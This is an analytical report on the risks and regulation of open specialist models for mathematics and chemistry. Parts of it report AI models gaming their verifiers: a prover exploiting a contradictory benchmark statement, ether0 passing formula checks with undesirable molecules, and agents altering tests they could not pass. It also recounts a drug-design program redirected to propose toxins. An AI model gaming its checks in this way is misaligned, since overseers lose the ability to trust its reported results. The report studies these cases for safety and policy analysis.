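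Some errors in a formal problem statement let a model prove the statement without solving the intended problem. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, is about a repeating sequence. Its Lean version assumed that the sequence did not repeat with any period shorter than a number N, but did not exclude zero from those periods. Every sequence repeats with period zero, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. DeepSeek's revised paper describes its own model exploiting this error, according to Jiang's thread. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

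Other errors make a problem impossible and lower the score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved three of the corrected statements and a Kimina model solved two. Correcting statements that were too easy lowered pass rates on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems.

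### What ProofGate found

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, audited 635 public miniF2F proofs for both kinds of failure. Of these, 438 came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. All 635 passed the kernel, and none contained "sorry". DeepSeek had originally released 439 proofs and later removed the false one, so the audit probably covers the corrected set.

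Eleven of the Kimina proofs failed a stricter standard because they used `native_decide`, a command that settles a question by compiling and running a program. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel. The 11 theorems may well be true, but compiler bugs have let people "prove" false statements.

The audit also scored how well each Lean statement matched the original problem. It rated about 33 (15.2%) of the 217 miniF2F test items solved by DeepSeek's model as mismatched. The mismatches are mostly a defect in the benchmark, since the model had to prove the statements it was given.

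The 15.2% figure comes from a program that compares the meaning of texts, which is a rough way to judge mathematics. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" hardly changes a sentence but can change whether a theorem is true. The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that human experts found, which is encouraging, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different problems.

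*Ground False*, a paper from the same conference, found far more errors in ProofNet. It used Lean checks, a language model and human review to examine 367 statements, and found that 204 (56%) did not faithfully express the original problem. Of these, 104 were false, so a perfect prover could solve at most 72% of the benchmark.

Yang and colleagues also tried to audit Goedel-Prover-V2, but the files described as its miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, with "sorry" in place of the proofs. Nobody can confirm the model's reported score of about 90% from that release, and the paper does not explicitly mention that the proofs are missing. The score could still be correct, since the developers may have uploaded the wrong files.

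### Checking statements as well as proofs

General models can also produce valid proofs that don't accomplish the task. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examined a project called Prove2Me, which aims to find a faster way to multiply large integers. Five of its ten parts had the status "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim, while the other two covered special cases. In another session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 21 theorems that passed the kernel but made no progress on the theorem the researchers wanted.

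Mickus and Petkevičius propose giving each result two grades on a scale from 0 to 4, one for what Lean has verified and one for how faithful a reviewer judges the result to be. The difference is

$$\Delta = L_{\text{tech}} - L_{\text{cred}}$$

A result that scored 4 on the first and 2 on the second would have a gap of 2. Publishing both scores would stop a project from presenting "Lean accepts it" as "we have solved the problem".

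*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that compares a mathematics paper with its Lean files. It traces everything a theorem depends on to see whether a "sorry" remains, and separately assesses whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for errors in 92 Lean translations, it caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A mathematician would still have to read each flagged statement to find the real errors.

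### How ether0 satisfied its chemistry checks

Narayanan and colleagues, who developed ether0, had a similar problem with molecules. In some tasks, the model had to propose a molecule with a given formula, and a program checked the answer. A formula gives only the number of each kind of atom, and the same atoms can be joined in many ways, some of them too unstable to be useful. The researchers found that on some open-ended tasks the model gave answers that passed the check but contained undesirable structures.

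The researchers screened out implausible molecules with their test for familiar rings and fragments, which they applied to tasks containing roughly half of the training problems. They also removed answers with undesirable structures when they combined the seven specialist copies into one model. The problem could return during reinforcement learning, so they added a bonus for better molecules in the last steps of the all-task stage.

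This is a sensible fix, but it doesn't replace an experiment. The test may accept a molecule made of familiar pieces that is impossible to make, and it may reject a new molecule because it contains an unfamiliar piece.

Two of ether0's tasks had a further weakness, because their checkers were trained models. One predicted how well a molecule dissolves in water, and the other predicted the product of a reaction. Both give a much weaker guarantee than Lean's kernel. The two tasks made up about 29% of the training problems. If a predictor is wrong about some type of molecule, training can push the chemistry model towards answers that the predictor wrongly accepts. Narayanan and colleagues do not report that this happened.

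### Whether this is a safety problem

There is a good case for treating these failures as ordinary quality problems. The known damage from DeepSeek's false proofs was a few wrong benchmark results. Volunteers noticed the fault in Lean within a day, DeepSeek corrected its paper, and newer versions of Lean do not have it. The model needed no hidden purpose to exploit the fault, because its training rewarded accepted proofs. A chemist who receives an impossible molecule from ether0 will probably discard it.

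The case for treating these cases as safety problems depends on how people hope to use proofs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes the appeal of a check that runs on a laptop and protects people from a model's mistakes without requiring them to read everything it writes. For that to work, the check has to withstand a model trained to pass it. DeepSeek's large model made 8,192 proof attempts in each round of reinforcement learning, enough to find rare faults in the checker that a human user might never encounter.

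Members of the Lean community also discussed whether a prover could tamper with the checking program, since Lean code can run commands on a computer. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data would contain no examples of it. Alex Meiburg replied that other AI agents had already altered tests they could not pass, but he saw no need to worry until a prover had run such a command. Nobody in the discussion reported a prover doing so.

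The risk is greater when engineers rely on a proof that their software is correct. A false proof on a benchmark loses someone a point, but engineers may test a program less because they believe it has been proved correct. If their theorem resembles the bank's, the program can have a valid proof and still let customers overdraw their accounts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a well-known correctness proof, had to revise its formal description many times to match the behavior the team wanted.

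Models have begun to write these descriptions too, as Leanstral did when it guessed what each piece of code was for. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could choose a statement that is easy to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems written in English. Their paper, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, reports that 87% to 99% of the answers compiled and that there was no evidence of systematic cheating when one model did both jobs. This is reassuring, but only for finished general models on short problems. The incentive to choose an easy statement is stronger for a prover in training, and a description of a large program has many more places where one could go unnoticed.

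## How much harm a narrow model could do

A model that answers every harmful request does little damage if its answers are useless or already easy to find. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. For one kind of harm, a simple version is

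$$\text{marginal risk} = (p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}) \times \text{severity}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability of the harm if the developer releases the model, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the probability if the developer does not. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly estimate the difference between the two probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right measure for open models.

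The increase should be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also points out that $p_{\text{without}}$ depends on whether the baseline includes other AI systems. If each company includes the models it expects from competitors, each can use them to excuse a reckless release.

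*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers choose different baselines, so total risk can rise unnoticed. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5% over its previous level. Each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by $1.05^{10}$, or about 1.63. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, share this worry about open models, because nobody can recall the earlier releases once the total risk looks too high.

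Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. A specialist model can be far below the frontier in most subjects and close to it in one, so a fair comparison has to assess each subject separately.

### A drug-design program turned towards poisons

The best-known demonstration of chemical risk involved a program much narrower than ether0. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US drug-discovery company, to speak about how someone might misuse its software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed part of the scoring in a program that proposes new drug molecules, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it.

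Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a drug discovery program generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers made none of the molecules and decided not to narrow down the list. They published the result in 2022 as a warning.

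King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic", which goes too far because nobody tested the new ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes more carefully that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not whether any particular new molecule is toxic.

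Refusal training would not have helped here, because the user of such a program chooses what to score and never types a request that the program could decline.

Several experts doubted that the result meant much in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that reversing the score was easy, but thought a real attack with an AI-designed chemical very unlikely. He argued that no model could reliably predict whether a molecule would be affordable to make in quantity, and that a weapon needs physical properties that a toxicity score does not measure. He added that attackers had little reason to want a new agent when old ones were effective enough. The Japan Times (2022) cites the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who thought that making and testing new designs was probably not worth the trouble. In Scientific American, Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University accepted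 that there were practical obstacles, but thought that fast generation could still speed up weapons work.

von Csefalvay also pointed out that these tools had existed for a long time. This is a good argument that one more such program adds little marginal risk, though it is less comforting about the total. He allowed that an agent made without controlled ingredients would interest attackers, but wrote that the models of 2022 did not help with that.

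That last point may be out of date. Advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, suggest in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) using AI planning tools to look for such gaps in the treaty's controls before attackers do. The suggestion makes sense only if the tools have some chance of finding them.

Newer molecule generators have the same weakness. *HybridMolGen* acknowledges that its method could generate toxic compounds, and it filters the output for predicted toxicity. The paper also promises to release the trained model with code that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, so people could run it on a good home computer without the filter.

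### From a design to a substance

A molecular design does no harm unless someone makes the molecule. According to the OPCW's advisers, the need for long practical experience, controlled ingredients, specialized equipment and suppliers has historically stopped people from making chemical weapons. Much of that experience is tacit knowledge.

AI planning tools weaken part of this barrier by suggesting reaction routes and conditions, and some vendors offer them with little or no check on who the user is. Automated laboratories may weaken it further. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's machines carry out the experiment. The OPCW report cites a count of 15 organizations that offer this service. The customer needs less manual skill, but the provider handles the materials and can screen each order. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, the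 provider therefore has a chance to stop a dangerous project.

Some researchers think people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that one determined person can learn difficult chemistry. It is weaker evidence about AI, because making an explosive is a different problem from making a nerve agent, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. He also managed without today's models, so the case raises the estimate of $p_{\text{without}}$ as well as $p_{\text{with}}$.

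### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, which is better evidence than a single case. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use for gene therapy.

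The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off. Participants received no technical instruction and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
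|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome, shown in the first row, was not statistically significant. The only significant difference in the table was in the last row (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

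The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean about two extra successes per 100 novices, or about nine at the top of the interval.

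AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Other studies found larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than both novices with only the internet and experts. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also reports that novices with AI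 can succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory.

These results are mostly consistent if AI helps more with planning than with handling cells and liquids. AISI's last finding is harder to reconcile with the trial, although novices' success with AI does not by itself show how many would have succeeded without it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and models from late 2026 would probably help more.

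### How far the trial applies to chemistry specialists

Biology has received more of this testing than chemistry, and the commentator osint4cbrne complains in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that AI safety tests mostly overlook chemical weapons. The trial is partly relevant to chemistry because both kinds of work depend on manual skill and on recognizing when something has gone wrong. But a poison, unlike a virus, cannot multiply, so a chemist has to make every gram of it. Scale and safe handling are therefore larger obstacles in chemistry, and the trial did not test either.

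ether0 and the general models in the trial differ even more than the subjects do. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to examine. ether0 could not be used this way because it can no longer hold a conversation. A novice would probably get less practical help from it than from the general models.

People who already know chemistry are the most likely to benefit from a specialist chemistry model, but the trial excluded people with comparable experience in biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use AI advice better because they notice when it is wrong. The trial's small effect on novices is therefore little reassurance about skilled users, although skilled users are far fewer and many already have other design software.

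Specialists might also make up for a weakness of the general models, which did badly in the trial when the work required analyzing genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a newer system built for biology, makes far fewer errors of this kind. A specialist could add more danger by correcting a general model's technical mistakes than by advising a novice on its own.

### What someone could misuse in mathematics

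Most theorems have no harmful use. The main exception is cryptography, where the safety of a system can depend on a mathematical problem being hard. In RSA, a common encryption method, the public key contains a number $N = p \times q$, and anyone who finds the two primes $p$ and $q$ can read the messages. A small number such as $3233 = 53 \times 61$ is easy to factor, but real keys have more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

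The strongest mathematical result by AI so far does not change this. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, a general model. An attacker trying to break encryption based on primes never needed the proof, because a factoring program that relied on the hypothesis would have run just as fast in 2025, when mathematicians already believed the hypothesis but could not prove it.

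The same release proved a generalized form of the hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on this generalized form, so the test is only now certain to be correct. It can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, so it helps people create RSA keys but not break them.

Other mathematics can break encryption. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem published in 1997 to break SIKE, a proposed encryption method that had reached a late round of a US government selection process. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Their breakthrough was seeing that the theorem applied to SIKE and turning it into an algorithm.

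AI also found new results in cryptography in 2026. Such a result is an immediate danger only if it gives a practical attack on a method in use, at its real key length. Many results in the field are of other kinds, such as proofs of security or attacks on weakened versions, which designers use to judge how much security margin the full version has left.

A Lean prover such as Goedel-Prover proves statements it is given, so it is poorly suited to finding an attack like the one on SIKE, where the attacker's main difficulty is discovering what to try. A general model that can read the literature, propose an idea and test it in code is closer to what an attacker needs. Open mathematics specialists that write programs can also test ideas in code, so they deserve more attention than pure provers, but there seems to be no published test of whether any of them can attack real encryption.

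### Attacks on software

Proof skills are closer to practical use in software security, where Leanstral has helped find bugs. But after finding a bug, an attacker still has to work out whether it can be exploited, write code that exploits it, reach a computer that runs the faulty program, and often get past other defenses.

General models already do much of this. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2025 they began to complete cybersecurity tasks that usually require ten years of experience. In 2023 they had managed only tasks for people with less than a year's experience. An attacker who can use such a model gains little from a prover that finds a few more bugs.

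Researchers could measure that addition with a randomized trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them had AI tools. A similar trial could give one group a general model and another group the same model with a prover, but nobody seems to have run one.

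Defenders benefit from provers too. A company can run an open prover on its private code without sharing it, and fix any bugs found before release. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly the owners of old software install fixes.

### Whether specialists matter when general models lead

In mathematics, open specialists probably add little dangerous ability. General models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and probably OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. AISI estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, so someone who wants a downloadable model does not have to wait long. The remaining advantage of specialists is their low cost. Leanstral, for example, costs $4 a problem, which makes checking a large amount of code affordable. That could be more useful to an attacker than the ability to prove a famous theorem.

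The answer is less clear in chemistry. Narayanan and colleagues compared ether0 with general models and found that it had the highest accuracy in every category of question where it had to write its own molecule or reaction. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. When each question came with one worked example, ether0 scored higher than every general model tested.

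ether0 also beat an older kind of specialist, the Molecular Transformer, at predicting the product of a reaction. It reached 70% after 46,000 training examples, while the Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% after nearly 480,000. This suggests that a developer can now make a capable chemistry specialist from a modest amount of data.

ether0's general rivals date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026. AISI reports that general models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on laboratory troubleshooting. In onepot-Bench, the most recent direct comparison, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the specialist GPT-Rosalind, but on basic questions. ether0's lead in molecular design may have disappeared, and only a new test could settle it.

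Specialist models still lead in some parts of chemistry, according to *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025), a review updated to September 2026. One specialist, ReactionT5, predicted the products of reactions with 97.5% accuracy and worked backwards from a product to its ingredients with 71.0% accuracy. Another, Chemma, scored 72.2% on a test of working backwards. Kumar and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures because the data and test conditions differ. Chemma's higher score therefore does not show that it is better than ReactionT5.

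Their review also describes systems in which a general model plans the work and calls a specialist program for the chemistry, so a would-be poisoner could use both. Comparing ether0's score with a general model's would miss this, because a specialist with a lower overall score could still supply the one step that the general model gets wrong. Comparing a general model alone with the same model using the specialist would give a better estimate of marginal risk.

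Keeping a specialist model's weights private would not stop a state or a large company from building its own. The last main stage of ether0's chemistry training used 384 graphics processors for four days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. At $2 to $3 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $75,000 to $110,000, not counting the earlier stages or the chemists' salaries. Withholding the weights therefore mainly affects people with less money or skill.

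Open release permanently removes that cost for everyone. A chemistry model that gives an attacker almost no help in 2026 could become more useful in 2027 if a better general model can check its designs and plan the laboratory work. Its developer could publish a safer version by then, but could not withdraw the old one.

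## What laws, company policies and licences require

Open release of a model can't be undone, so a legal duty to assess the model helps only if it applies before release. Most AI laws that impose such a duty cover models that took a great deal of computing to train and can do many kinds of work. Few specialist models meet both conditions.

In the table, compute means the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training.

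| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute trigger | Must the model be general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | In force since August 2025 | $10^{23}$ | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force since August 2025 | $10^{25}$, or a Commission decision | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $10^{26}$ | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Yes |
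| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | $10^{26}$ | Yes |
| Energy Department bill, 2025 | Bill | $10^{26}$ | No |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Bill | None | No |

### Which models the European Union counts as general-purpose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the AI Act covers. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called this test indicative, which leaves room for exceptions such as narrow models. For example, PYMNTS reports that a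 model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took as much compute as a general model's.

Goedel-Prover and ether0 probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. Goedel-Prover writes only Lean, and ether0 answers in SMILES and can no longer hold a conversation. DeepSeekMath is a harder case because it can also write programs and answer questions on many academic subjects. Leanstral accepts images and any coding task, so Mistral would have difficulty arguing that it is narrow.

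The EU AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models have little to do with harmful requests. The provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only models with "systemic risk" need safety evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, but it could not designate a narrow chemistry model, however dangerous, because this power covers only general-purpose models.

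According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a free and open-source licence can exempt a model from some of the Act's duties if the licence allows use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, and a developer who charges for commercial use loses the exemption.

The Act also excludes models that developers make and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It would be hard to argue that ether0 qualifies, because FutureHouse lets anyone use it commercially.

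### When retraining makes someone a provider

Most specialist models are modified versions of existing models, often ones made by another organization. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, that person's duties as a provider cover only the modification.

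A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeekMath has 7 billion parameters, and its continued pretraining used 500 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 2.1 \times 10^{22}$$

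DeepSeekMath's starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, had trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, which took $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The mathematics training used a quarter as much compute, below the one-third threshold. An outside company would have had to train on about 670 billion tokens to cross it.

The true mathematics share is smaller, at an eighth, because DeepSeek had built the code model from an earlier general model trained on another 2 trillion tokens. Counting both runs doubles the original compute.

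DeepSeek, however, made all of these models itself. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, while a developer's changes to its own model count as part of that model's lifecycle. On that reading, DeepSeek would add up all the training, about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is above the general-purpose threshold. The same training could therefore create duties for DeepSeek but not for an outside developer. DeepSeek would have until August 2027 to comply under the Act, because it released the models before August 2025.

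FutureHouse built ether0 on a model from another company, Mistral. The last main stage of chemistry training ran on 384 processors for four days. If each processor ran at 30% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, the stage took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This would exceed a third of the compute used to train the original model only if Mistral had trained that 24-billion-parameter model on fewer than about 830 billion tokens. Developers usually train models of that size on several trillion tokens.

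A modifier's legal status can depend on what another company discloses. The result for ether0 could change if FutureHouse could not know or estimate Mistral's figure, because the guidelines then replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. ether0 would be slightly above that threshold at 30% of peak speed and below it at 20%.

Later training stages add little to these compute totals. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning produced about 9.2 million answers. At 1,000 tokens each, training on them would take less than 2% of the compute used for continued pretraining. But a small amount of training can greatly change how often a model refuses requests, as training on 1,000 worked solutions did for s1.1. A rule that measures modifications by compute will miss almost all changes of this kind.

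### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), these are models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

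The open specialist models are far below California's training-compute threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 2.4 quadrillion training tokens to reach it, more than 500 times what DeepSeekMath and its predecessors used. DeepSeekMath-V2 belongs to a family of much larger models that began with DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

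A chemistry model could still cause the harm that frontier AI laws describe. California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both mean a significant and foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Neither law would apply if ether0 gave the same help, because ether0 is not a frontier model.

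New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. The state's governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act also exempts academic research, so a university's theorem prover would probably be exempt whatever its size. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

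A specialist model is more likely to fall under these laws if a leading company makes it from a frontier model. The RAISE Act requires developers to publish a report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind from a model above the threshold, the original training would count towards GPT-Rosalind's total. OpenAI might argue that a science model is not designed for general output, and the definition gives that argument some support.

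### Bills before Congress

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's three tests of breadth and its compute threshold of $10^{26}$. A federal official setting the threshold would have to consider advances in training efficiency. Such advances let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would only let the official raise it.

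The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of the marginal-risk test, excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore argue that a web search already provides the same help, but not that a competitor's general model does. FutureHouse used both arguments to defend ether0. The bill also treats releasing a frontier model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

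Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. All three are about frontier or advanced AI, so they would cover an open chemistry model from a nonprofit only if they defined such AI by what a model can do in its own field.

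Another bill, from 2025, would drop the breadth test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covers any model above $10^{26}$ operations, and that the Secretary of Energy could change this definition only with Congress's approval. A narrow model could qualify in principle, but none of the open specialists comes close to the threshold.

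The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, Sen. Mark Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate, is the one most likely to cover a specialist model. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The definition doesn't require a minimum amount of compute or a broad range of abilities. A new board would develop tests to determine which abilities count.

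Under this bill, a provider would have to register such a model before release and give the National Security Agency access to it, including the weights, at least 21 days in advance. A provider that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide that access. After that, it could have to pay at least $100,000 a day. The developer of an open model could take down its own download page within seven days but could not withdraw copies other people had already downloaded.

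Warner's definition is too broad. Almost any molecule generator "could be modified" to search for poisons, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did by reversing part of its generator's score. Unless the board interpreted the phrase narrowly, small drug-discovery groups might have to register ordinary research software, though the bill lets providers contest the need to register.

### China

China's rules matter because many open specialist models, including DeepSeekMath, Qwen2.5-Math and ChemLLM, come from there. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers think this is closing its gap with the United States.

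The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules could therefore cover a public chatbot based on a small mathematics model, but would not cover a laboratory that used the same model internally. It is less clear how they apply to someone who only posts weights for others to download.

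China's technical requirements set refusal rates for models, which the EU and US rules above do not. In a 2024 document, the national cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to test their models on two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The second limit guards against over-refusal. ether0's 80% refusal rate would fall short of the 95% minimum if the questions were comparable.

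The risks that the refusal questions must cover are mostly political content, violence and discrimination, so a chemistry model could pass without being asked about nerve agents. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, but it is voluntary.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that links safeguards to dangerous abilities in a few fields, including biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. This approach suits specialist models better than a compute threshold does. But the frameworks focus on each company's most capable models, so a company may never test its specialist models for these abilities.

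The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers distilled models and small updates if their abilities increase unexpectedly, and major changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as publishing its weights. A narrow chemistry model could be covered if someone noticed an unexpected increase in its abilities.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. A small specialist trained from an older model would not trigger either test. Both policies also called for new tests after several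 months of progress in fine-tuning, but these were meant to track improvements to the main models.

The gap matters more at Google, which publishes scientific models such as TxGemma, than at Anthropic, whose main products are general models. Google DeepMind has sometimes been careful with a specialist model. It consulted more than 50 outside experts on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, before announcing it in May 2024. It later released the weights only on request and for non-commercial use. It announced the model shortly before publishing its framework, so the framework was not the reason for this care.

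These policies do not bind FutureHouse or DeepSeek. Mistral AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Leanstral is unlikely to meet that definition, so Mistral could release it without a safety test and without breaking these commitments.

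### What licences forbid

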